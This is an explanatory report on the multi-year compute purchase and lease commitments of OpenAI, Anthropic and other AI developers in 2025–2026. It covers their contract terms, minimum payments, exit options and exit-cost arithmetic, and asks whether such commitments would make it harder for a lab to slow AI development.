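# Multi-year compute purchase commitments and the cost of slowing AI development

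## What compute commitments are and how they could hinder a slowdown

A compute commitment is an AI company's promise to buy or lease computing capacity over several years. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to build and run AI models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rely on other companies for compute, and both have signed contracts worth many times their yearly revenue. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 and largely cannot back out, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*. OpenAI has promised its cloud partners more than $730 billion, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site, although many of the sums in that total are upper limits.

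An AI developer, or lab, that has made compute commitments this large might find it harder to slow down later, even if a new model looked dangerous or a government asked it to stop. It would still have to pay its bills, but without the growth that was meant to cover them.

Commitments are narrower than spending plans, though press reports often treat the two as the same. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026. By July, the projection for spending up to 2030 had reportedly reached $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and an investor presentation from the same month reportedly gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A company can cut a forecast without owing anyone money, but it still owes any minimum it has signed for.

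### Training, inference and the gigawatt

Labs use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model, and the lab pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference runs the finished model for users, so its cost rises with use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses an AI system ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. The same chips can often handle both training and inference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. These are bounds because Anthropic does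 not disclose the exact split.

Contracts state compute in dollars, chips or, increasingly, gigawatts of electric power. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). Each type of chip draws a known amount of power, so an analyst can estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, used this method to estimate that OpenAI's data centers hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a standard for comparison. Analysts can also use gigawatts to add up capacity across different makers' chips, such as Google's and Nvidia's. But a gigawatt of new chips does far more calculation than a gigawatt of old ones, so gigawatts measure the size of a building project better than they measure computing. OpenAI sets its own targets in gigawatts, and in April 2026 it announced that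 it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

Building one gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $45 billion. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Foxconn, a Taiwanese server maker, puts a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for hardware, which is close to Epoch AI's hardware estimate. Estimates from late 2025 varied more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein explained the gap by saying that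 Nvidia had later, more expensive generations of chips in mind.

A lab that rents pays by the year instead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the price at $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year. Epoch AI estimates a lower annual cost, $8.5 billion per gigawatt, for a large cloud company that owns and runs its own site. Part of the gap is presumably the owner's profit on the rental. Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on how long the servers last, rising to $13 billion a year if they last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven.

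Switching the machines off would save the cost of electricity, which is perhaps a tenth of the yearly total. Epoch AI's assumptions about price and usage imply a power bill of roughly $0.6 billion a year for the whole gigawatt, and Foxconn estimates $1.3 billion. Most of the remaining cost is for equipment that somebody has already bought.

### Why labs order a year or more ahead

Companies cannot buy a gigawatt of data-center capacity on short notice. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centers take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, even at what Epoch AI calls extraordinary speed. The buyer also needs chips and a site with a large grid connection. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the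 public, that chips and data-center equipment could run short and that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections.

Recent deals have about the lead times this implies. Anthropic (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had signed for several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips, which will start coming online in 2027. OpenAI agreed in August to take up to roughly 8 gigawatts from a complex in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can also buy at the last minute, but short-term compute usually costs more per unit.

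So a lab has to guess its revenue a year or two ahead and commit to buying compute based on that guess. On the podcast, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year. Had he assumed that this would continue, he could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027. But if revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. Growth that arrived a year late would also bankrupt it.

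Ordering too little compute is also risky, because customers who hit usage limits and outages go to a rival, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes. Anthropic made this mistake in 2025, when demand for its coding tool exceeded its capacity and it had to limit free use and raise some prices. Muppidi and Huang trace its run of large contracts to that shortage. Such contracts complicate a slowdown because a lab that decides to slow down this year will still receive, and owe money for, capacity it ordered when it expected to keep growing.

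### Who pays whom

A lab gets its chips through several other companies, most of which have spent or borrowed money expecting the lab to pay. The table below includes neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that its backers set up to borrow money, own one set of assets and lease them out.

| Party | Examples | What it provides | Who pays it |
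|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | OpenAI, Anthropic | AI models | Customers and investors |
| Cloud company or neocloud | Oracle, Fluidstack | Capacity that is ready to use | The lab |
| Chipmaker | Nvidia, Broadcom | Chips and racks | The cloud company, or a vehicle that leases the racks to the lab |
| Data-center developer | TeraWulf, Crusoe | Site, power access and building | The cloud company, through rent |
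| Lender | JPMorgan, Apollo-managed funds | Money for chips and construction | The developer or the vehicle, out of rent |
| Utility | Local power companies | Electricity and grid connection | The data center's operator |

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's projects, a site called Lake Mariner, is financed. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for capacity, and Fluidstack pays rent, under an initial ten-year lease, to project companies sponsored by the developer TeraWulf. Those companies borrowed $3.2 billion to construct the buildings and repay the debt from the rent. The chips are financed separately. A vehicle named AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, who have committed $34.5 billion, to buy racks of TPUs as they become available, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The investors are repaid only as Anthropic pays, although Broadcom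 and Google have agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* describes a similar structure at OpenAI's first big American site, in Abilene, Texas. Oracle leases the site for 17 years and supplies OpenAI with computing. The site's owner, a joint vehicle of Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl, borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan. If Oracle stopped paying, JPMorgan would get the land and the data center but would have no claim on Crusoe or Blue Owl. OpenAI owes the bank nothing, but the loan makes sense only if OpenAI or another tenant continues to need the building.

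Utilities come last in the chain. New data centers can require grid connections, network upgrades and extra power plants, and who pays for these is still unsettled in much of the United States. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centers need, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, but it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

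A lab's commitment also appears in its suppliers' accounts as part of their remaining performance obligations, or backlog, which are contracted sales not yet counted as revenue. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion in December 2026, and OpenAI may account for about 45% of it. The German investor site calculated that percentage by dividing the full value of OpenAI's contract by the backlog, so it is an upper estimate.

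### The claim, link by link

Economists use the term lock-in for a related problem. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He showed that chance events can leave an economy on a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change. For a lab, lock-in can simply mean that past choices have made changing course more expensive. It would come mostly from contracts, and from the debts other companies have taken on because of them, rather than from adoption. Because contracts have amounts and end dates, it should be easier to measure than the lock-in Arthur modelled, and perhaps easier to undo.

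According to the argument that compute commitments hinder a slowdown, a lab needs revenue to make its fixed payments and new models to earn that revenue. A lab that stops making new models would therefore risk insolvency, and the third parties who depend on its payments would resist the decision to stop.

There is good evidence for the first link. About 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic listed in an earlier draft of its prospectus was non-cancelable or due regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $46 billion based on second-quarter figures and about $67 billion based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion cited in Understanding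 AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Revenue is catching up with that cost, but only through growth, and Understanding AI warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand levels off. Anthropic could cover the gap for a while from the roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June.

The main evidence that revenue depends on new models comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the matter. He said on the podcast that a lab which only served its current models would fall behind and lose its demand. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi similarly reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models keep advancing, and that it will not slow development alone. Both statements assume that rivals keep developing new models. If every leading lab stopped together, older models would keep their customers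 for longer, and revenue would depend much less on new ones.

Compute commitments can threaten a lab's solvency during a pause because they limit how far it can cut its compute spending. If a pause reduced revenue, a lab without commitments could shrink its compute bill to match, while a lab with fixed minimums would still owe them. These payments are not themselves a reason to keep training, since the lab owes them whether or not it stops. The useful measure is exit cost, which is what the buyer still owes or loses if it stops, minus what it can recover by cancelling, reselling or reusing the capacity. Exit cost excludes revenue from customers lost to a competitor, since a lab with no commitments would also lose that revenue.

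Shareholders of third parties such as Oracle and CoreWeave lose money when OpenAI's growth slows. On December 4, 2026, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% and CoreWeave's fell 12.2% after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and was almost 20% below its internal plan. These drops don't show whether the companies would try to prevent a slowdown in AI development, or whether they could.

### Four kinds of slowdown

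"Slowing down" can mean any of four decisions, and the chain does not bear on them equally.

- Halting a training run: a lab stops a half-trained model after a worrying test result.
- Capping compute for research and training: a lab decides that this work may use no more than a third of its chips for a year. Anthropic used at least two thirds in the first half of 2026, so such a cap would leave it with a third of its capacity or more to put to other work.
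- Withholding new models: a lab finishes a model but does not release it, and goes on selling the older one.
- Cutting the growth of total compute: a lab with 3.5 gigawatts decides to stay there next year. Anthropic, which expects to have slightly more than that in 2026, aims to double it.

The main objection to the claim is that a lab can move compute from training to inference, so chips that stop training models can serve paying customers instead. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Contracts can also change, and some already allow early termination. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice starting in 2027.

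## What OpenAI, Anthropic and others have agreed to buy

The cost of a slowdown to a lab depends on which contracts it has signed. Anthropic had to disclose its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders rely on suppliers' statements and press reports, which give a less complete list of its contracts.

### OpenAI's contracts

The amounts below come mostly from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*. The last column shows when the companies announced each deal. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

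| Supplier | Amount | Capacity | Period | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Up to 4.5 GW | About five years from 2027 | July 2025; press reported the price in September |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | – | – | October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | – | Seven years at first, then eight | November 2025 and February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion in three contracts | – | – | March, May and September 2025 |
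| Cerebras | More than $20 billion | 750 MW in the first deal | To 2028 | January 2026, later enlarged |
| AMD | No published price | 6 GW | From late 2026 | October 2025 |
| Broadcom | No published price | 10 GW | To the end of 2029 | October 2025 |
| Nvidia | No purchase price; letter of intent | 10 GW | From late 2026 | September 2025 |

The first five rows add up to $730.4 billion, which explains the total of "more than $730 billion" in the press. Oracle and Microsoft account for three quarters of it. The total excludes the three chipmakers' 26 gigawatts. Of the three chip deals, only AMD's is a firm contract. Nvidia's is a letter of intent, a statement of planned terms that is usually not binding, and Broadcom and OpenAI have never published their financial terms.

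Adding the cost of those chips to the $730 billion could count the same spending twice. A cloud company's fee covers the chips in its data centers, so if Oracle buys AMD's chips and installs them for OpenAI, OpenAI pays for them through Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so AMD's six gigawatts would cost about $180 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much of that is already included in the cloud contracts.

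Oracle's price looks like ordinary rent for capacity in full use. Spread evenly, $300 billion over five years is $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year for each of the 4.5 gigawatts, which is within the $10–15 billion that Amodei gave as the going rate. The contract runs from 2027, so most of the payments are still to come.

### Stargate

Stargate is an investment plan, though people often list it as another contract. The plan, announced at the White House in January 2025, was for a new company to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The Japanese investor SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were also to invest. In September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026)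 still described Stargate as a $500 billion plan whose costs those four companies expected to share.

OpenAI now uses the name Stargate for its whole data-center program, including the Abilene site and the 4.5 gigawatts that Oracle agreed to supply in 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI had 10 gigawatts under contract, matching the goal it had set for Stargate.

The $500 billion and Oracle's $300 billion overlap. The $500 billion is roughly the cost of building 10 gigawatts of capacity, which would come to $450 billion at about $45 billion per gigawatt. The $300 billion is what OpenAI will pay to use some of that capacity once it is built. Data center builders spend the money first and earn it back in rent, so adding the two figures counts much of the same computing twice.

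### Why OpenAI's totals range from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Shortly before, he had described plans for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Oracle come to 30.5 gigawatts, and building 30 gigawatts at $45 billion per gigawatt would cost $1.35 trillion. So Altman's figure was probably the cost of building everything OpenAI had announced, whoever paid for it. That total would have included Nvidia's letter of intent, and treating it as OpenAI's debt to its suppliers overstates that debt by a wide margin.

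The February 2026 target of about $600 billion ran only to 2030, so it covered fewer years than Altman's figure, and it presumably left out construction that partners would finance. OpenAI had also scaled back some of its plans by then, so changed definitions explain only part of the drop. Another figure that circulated in 2026, $665 billion, also appears to estimate spending up to 2030. It may differ from $600 billion because of rounding or because it counts different years.

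It is unclear whether the $750 billion figure is a forecast or a total of signed contracts. It first appeared as July's spending forecast, but in December the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times (2026), reported that OpenAI had signed up for around $750 billion in computing commitments by the end of the decade. That is a plausible total for signed contracts, since the five cloud contracts alone come to $730 billion. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* notes that some other counts are slightly higher because they treat later expansions differently. But the end date fits a forecast better, since Amazon's extension runs for eight years and won't end until well after 2030.

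The cloud contracts OpenAI has signed appear to be worth up to about $730–750 billion. The minimum it must pay is lower, but OpenAI has not published how much lower.

### Anthropic's contracts

Tom's Hardware compiled most of the amounts below from the prospectus that Anthropic made public on October 26, 2026. Trainium is Amazon's AI chip. SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

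| Supplier | Amount | Capacity or hardware | Period | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | TPUs, about 3.5 GW | Five-year leases, mostly from 2027 | April 2026 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | October 2025, enlarged in April 2026 |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | TPUs | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Autumn 2026 |
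| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Up to 5 GW, including Trainium | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia chips | Into 2029 | May 2026, enlarged by October |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Nvidia chips | November 2026 to May 2033 | November 2025, later enlarged |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Nvidia chips | Into 2033 | Autumn 2026 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Nvidia chips | Into 2034 | Autumn 2026 |
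| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | AMD chips | First capacity in 2027 | Autumn 2026 |

Some of these deals have grown quickly. Anthropic's first large Google deal, in October 2025, was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. It gave Anthropic up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2026. The SpaceXAI deal started at $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion by May 2029, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, an overview by the investment firm InterCapital. The total had reached $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and $120.5 billion in the late-October version. Anthropic expected full delivery in December 2026, at which point the bill would be about $3.1 billion a month. The minimum in the Microsoft deal rose from $31.4 billion to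 $44.9 billion between the same two versions, with no change in its dates.

Only a small part of these commitments had appeared in press releases. In early September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the commitments in Anthropic's announcements at just over $180 billion. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a total about five times as large. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so its list may be missing contracts too.

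The words "at least" and "up to" make a large difference to these figures. The Amazon deal's minimum of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year. According to InterCapital, the deal secures up to five gigawatts, which would cost $50 billion a year or more at the rates Amodei gave. The capacity will arrive in stages and Trainium chips may be cheaper, but the minimum is still probably far below what Anthropic would spend if it used the full five gigawatts. The SpaceXAI figure may overstate spending, because it is based on Anthropic keeping the full capacity until 2029, and Anthropic can leave the contract much sooner.

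Reports give different figures for Broadcom's row. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, a Reuters article in Business Standard, gives $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of TPU capacity, while others give $161.2 billion for Anthropic's leases with Broadcom. The smaller figure may cover only one of several leases, which would leave $36 billion for the rest.

### How Anthropic's total reached $900 billion

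News reports have given at least five different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Most of them agree once it is clear what each one counts.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $55 billion | End of 2025 | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
| $265.6 billion | End of June 2026 | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
| $518 billion | September draft | Six partners, with Broadcom's leases, SpaceXAI's maximum and AMD's expected sales |
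| $542–567 billion | Fortune's count | $417 billion in agreements, plus $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum from the October filing | Every deal in the previous table |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment | Purchase commitments and leases, without deals that have no fixed dollar amount |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | The same, updated |

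The amounts that CNA listed add up to the $518 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $252.5 billion in minimums, and Broadcom's leases for another $161.2 billion. Together they make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or due regardless of use. The remaining fifth is SpaceXAI's maximum of $84.5 billion and the $20 billion or more that AMD expected to supply. Treating the full $518 billion as a fixed debt therefore overstates it by about $100 billion, even on the September figures.

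By October the list also included Nscale, Lambda and the TPU capacity planned for 2028–2031, and some older deals had grown. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion, which IBTimes UK reported, equals the top of Tom's Hardware's range and is probably the sum of the same deals. Up to $150 billion of that total is Anthropic's own estimate of what it may pay for chips that don't have a fixed price yet.

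UA.News, relaying Fortune's count, reported that Anthropic had entered into the $417 billion in agreements by December 31, 2025. The figure more likely describes a later point in 2026, because Google's and Amazon's current minimums only start in April and May 2026, and Anthropic's minimum purchases at the end of 2025 were about $55 billion.

Anthropic gave its own total in the amendment of November 2. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in all, but only $320.0 billion in the prospectus's table of contractual obligations, which therefore omits nearly two thirds of what Anthropic has agreed to pay. Purchases account for $313.8 billion of the amount in the table. The remaining $6.2 billion is for leases, far less than Broadcom's leases alone, probably because American accounting rules have a company record a lease once it can use the equipment, and Broadcom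 has yet to deliver most of the TPUs.

Leases also distort the growth rate. The total appears to rise sixteenfold in nine months, from $55 billion to $895.4 billion, but only the second figure includes equipment leases. Purchase commitments alone rose a little less than sixfold, from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion by June and $313.8 billion by September. Most of the increase came in the second quarter, when the large Google and Amazon minimums began.

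The $895.4 billion also includes large amounts that the October filing did not describe. The deals in Anthropic's table above with fixed or maximum amounts total $637 billion, so at least $258 billion must come from other contracts or from interest on Broadcom's leases, which the table leaves out. Long data center leases probably make up much of this remainder. UA.News reports agreements lasting up to 20 years, and the total extends to 2045, while none of the listed deals with a stated end date runs past 2036.

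Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10 and filed another amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a week later. Reuters still put the commitments at nearly $900 billion in *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), after Anthropic priced its shares on November 18. These totals exclude another $150–175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) also lists. These could bring Anthropic's payments to more than $1 trillion.

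### Commitments against revenue

OpenAI's commitments of around $750 billion are 15 times its annualized revenue, which was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are 11 times its annualized revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October. They are 26 times its actual revenue for the twelve months to September, which thezvi gives as $35 billion, and almost 200 times its 2025 revenue, which was $4.59 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

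All these ratios overstate the burden because they divide many years of payments by one year of revenue. It is more useful to compare the payments due in a given year with that year's revenue.

Anthropic could cover next year's committed compute payments from its current revenue, but it would have little left for salaries, sales and any compute it buys at short notice. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027. That is 87% of Anthropic's annualized October revenue and about 1.8 times its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, when those costs were roughly $9.8 billion, or 58% of revenue.

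The payments get larger after the first year. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $450 billion is due by 2030 and about another $450 billion by 2045. Subtracting the first year leaves about $380 billion for October 2027 through the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise about 45% from its October level to match that, and more to pay its other costs. Its run rate grew by $10 billion in October alone. Anthropic therefore needs continued growth to meet the schedule, but much less growth than a ratio of 11 suggests.

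OpenAI has not published a payment schedule. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate, and OpenAI will owe money to Microsoft, Amazon and others at the same time. Its revenue had also stopped growing by November. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would pay for a little over two years of the Oracle contract. On these figures, OpenAI needs growth more urgently than Anthropic, although OpenAI's total commitments are smaller.

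Customers have promised the labs far less than the labs have promised their suppliers. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, and customers who pay by use can usually cut their spending at any time. Anthropic's run rate doesn't show how much of its revenue customers have committed to. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, according to National Law Review, so the result is what it would earn in a year if customers kept spending at the same rate. Most of Anthropic's supply contracts oblige it to pay for at least five years.

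### Developers that own their hardware

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own much of the hardware they use to develop AI. Google designs TPUs and runs them in its own data centers. Meta builds data centers for its own models, though it also rents computing capacity from cloud companies. SpaceXAI owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses under a contract between the two companies, according to UA.News.

A developer that has already paid for its chips owes no rent on them if it stops training. It still loses money as the chips age, and it may owe lenders or have new equipment on order, but leaving a data center idle doesn't breach a supply contract. Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses that don't depend on selling access to the newest model. Any lock-in from purchase commitments should be weaker for them than for OpenAI and Anthropic.

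Some AI developers sell computing capacity to their competitors. SpaceXAI would earn about $37 billion a year from Anthropic at full delivery, and Google sells Anthropic TPU capacity. If Anthropic slowed down and used less compute, SpaceXAI could lose a large customer, but it would get those chips back for its own models.

Anthropic is moving partway toward this arrangement. Under its Anthropic Direct program, outside companies provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of data centers while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. Observer relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic also agreed in September to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not confirm. Anthropic Direct makes the company less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. But because Anthropic is leasing the chips rather than buying them, it will still owe rent if it stops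 using them.

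## How the contracts bind: minimum payments, stages and exit terms

A lab that stops using its compute may owe almost the full price of the contract or only three months' rent, depending on the exit terms it negotiated. Anthropic has agreements at both extremes and several in between.

### Minimum spending

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Using less compute than these minimums cover won't save it any money. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, and similar terms apply to Amazon.

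Lawyers call this a take-or-pay term, meaning that the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. The payment for any period is:

payment = max(usage charge, minimum)

Suppose Amazon applied its minimum year by year, at the average of $11 billion. If Anthropic used $14 billion of compute in a year, it would pay $14 billion. If it used $6 billion, it would still pay $11 billion, including a shortfall payment of $5 billion.

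A lab saves a dollar for every dollar of compute it gives up, until its spending falls to the contract minimum. Below that, it pays the same however much compute it uses, so it could do a training run on otherwise idle chips almost for free.

Once Amazon has delivered the full five gigawatts, Anthropic could probably give up over three quarters of that compute before the minimum payment took effect. It can cut less in the early years.

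The published minimums are totals for the whole term, so they don't show how often Google and Amazon check for a shortfall. If they check only at the end, Anthropic could pause for a year and make up the spending later. If they check every year, Anthropic would lose whatever it paid for unused capacity during the pause. Natural gas contracts, which have long used take-or-pay terms, often let buyers who have paid for gas they didn't take collect it later. A cloud company can't store unused chip time, so it could offer the same right only by setting aside capacity in a later year.

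### Equipment leases

Anthropic's leases with Broadcom are stricter than a minimum-payment contract. Anthropic owes about $161.2 billion in rent over five-year terms, or roughly $32 billion a year, regardless of how much it uses the chips. Neither company can cancel unless there is a default.

The leases are strict partly because the special-purpose vehicles that buy the chips have little income besides Anthropic's rent, so their lenders need to know that the rent will keep coming. American commercial law supports this through its rules for finance leases, in which the lessor mainly provides the money. A business that has accepted the equipment generally has to keep paying even if the equipment later proves unsatisfactory, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" obligation.

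Anthropic can postpone some of the cash payments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, it can cover eligible quarterly rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If a slowdown reduced Anthropic's revenue, postponing payments could become more expensive just when the company needed to do it.

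Some deals also include a standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays the creditor if the company it backs does not. Anthropic's arrangement with Volta, a seven-month-old start-up, includes a $1.3 billion letter from J.P. Morgan, according to the news site Forkast.

### Stages and delivery conditions

Suppliers have not yet built much of the capacity they have sold, so many contracts are divided into stages, or tranches. Each stage takes effect only when a condition is met, such as the delivery of one gigawatt.

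Nscale, a neocloud, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and that Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic will therefore pay the contract's maximum value of $44.6 billion only if all the capacity arrives. Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its targets for delivery or availability, or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Otherwise, it has to keep paying into 2033 for the capacity it has accepted.

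Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion under their staged deal, but it can end the agreement for any tranche that Microsoft fails to deliver.

Lambda, another neocloud, has yet to lease the facility for $34.9 billion of its $41.3 billion deal with Anthropic. Either company can end that part of the deal if Lambda doesn't get the lease in time, Tom's Hardware reports. That part probably involves a 700-megawatt campus in Nueces County, Texas, where Nvidia holds the lease, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*. If so, Anthropic's ability to exit depends on whether Lambda reaches an agreement with Nvidia, its chip supplier and one of its investors. Once Lambda has the lease, Anthropic can leave only if Lambda breaches the contract or misses its delivery milestones.

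All these conditions protect Anthropic if a supplier is late. They help a lab that no longer wants the compute only if a supplier misses a deadline around the same time.

Stages can also depend on the buyer's success. In April 2026, Broadcom told investors that it would supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*). Particle.news' *Broadcom Signs 2031 Google TPU Deal* adds that Anthropic's use of that capacity depended on its continued commercial performance and that the companies were still negotiating the financing. A condition like this could automatically shrink a lab's commitments if the lab's growth slowed. The condition may not have lasted, since Anthropic's October prospectus describes the Broadcom leases as non-cancelable.

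### Ending a contract on notice

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI are its easiest to leave. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can end the relevant agreement with 90 days' written notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the agreements would end in late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

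At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from the start of January until those dates, depending on how the monthly fee divides between the two agreements. Even the higher figure is less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion in the headlines. If Anthropic gave notice later, it would owe about $9.3 billion for the last three months.

SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and it seems to have wanted that freedom more than Anthropic did. According to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, Elon Musk described the original arrangement as a 180-day lease followed by a mutual 90-day notice period. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computers back. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company can also use its compute for its own AI products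 and was training Grok 5 at one of the two sites. A short notice period lowers the cost of slowing down, but it also makes a lab's compute supply less secure. If Anthropic gave up this capacity in order to slow down, SpaceX, a direct competitor, could train on it.

### Letters of intent

Two months after OpenAI and Nvidia signed their letter of intent, Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement. Until they do, OpenAI can generally withdraw without paying for the chips. American courts can, however, enforce a letter of intent if its wording shows that the parties meant to be bound, and they sometimes hold companies to a promise to negotiate in good faith.

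### Calculating the exit cost

In present value, a contract's exit cost is:

exit cost = Σ (Mₜ − Rₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Mₜ is the minimum payment due in year t, and Rₜ is what the lab recovers that year by reselling or reusing the capacity. The discount rate, r, gives later payments less weight than immediate ones. If the lab can cancel, Mₜ falls to zero after the notice period.

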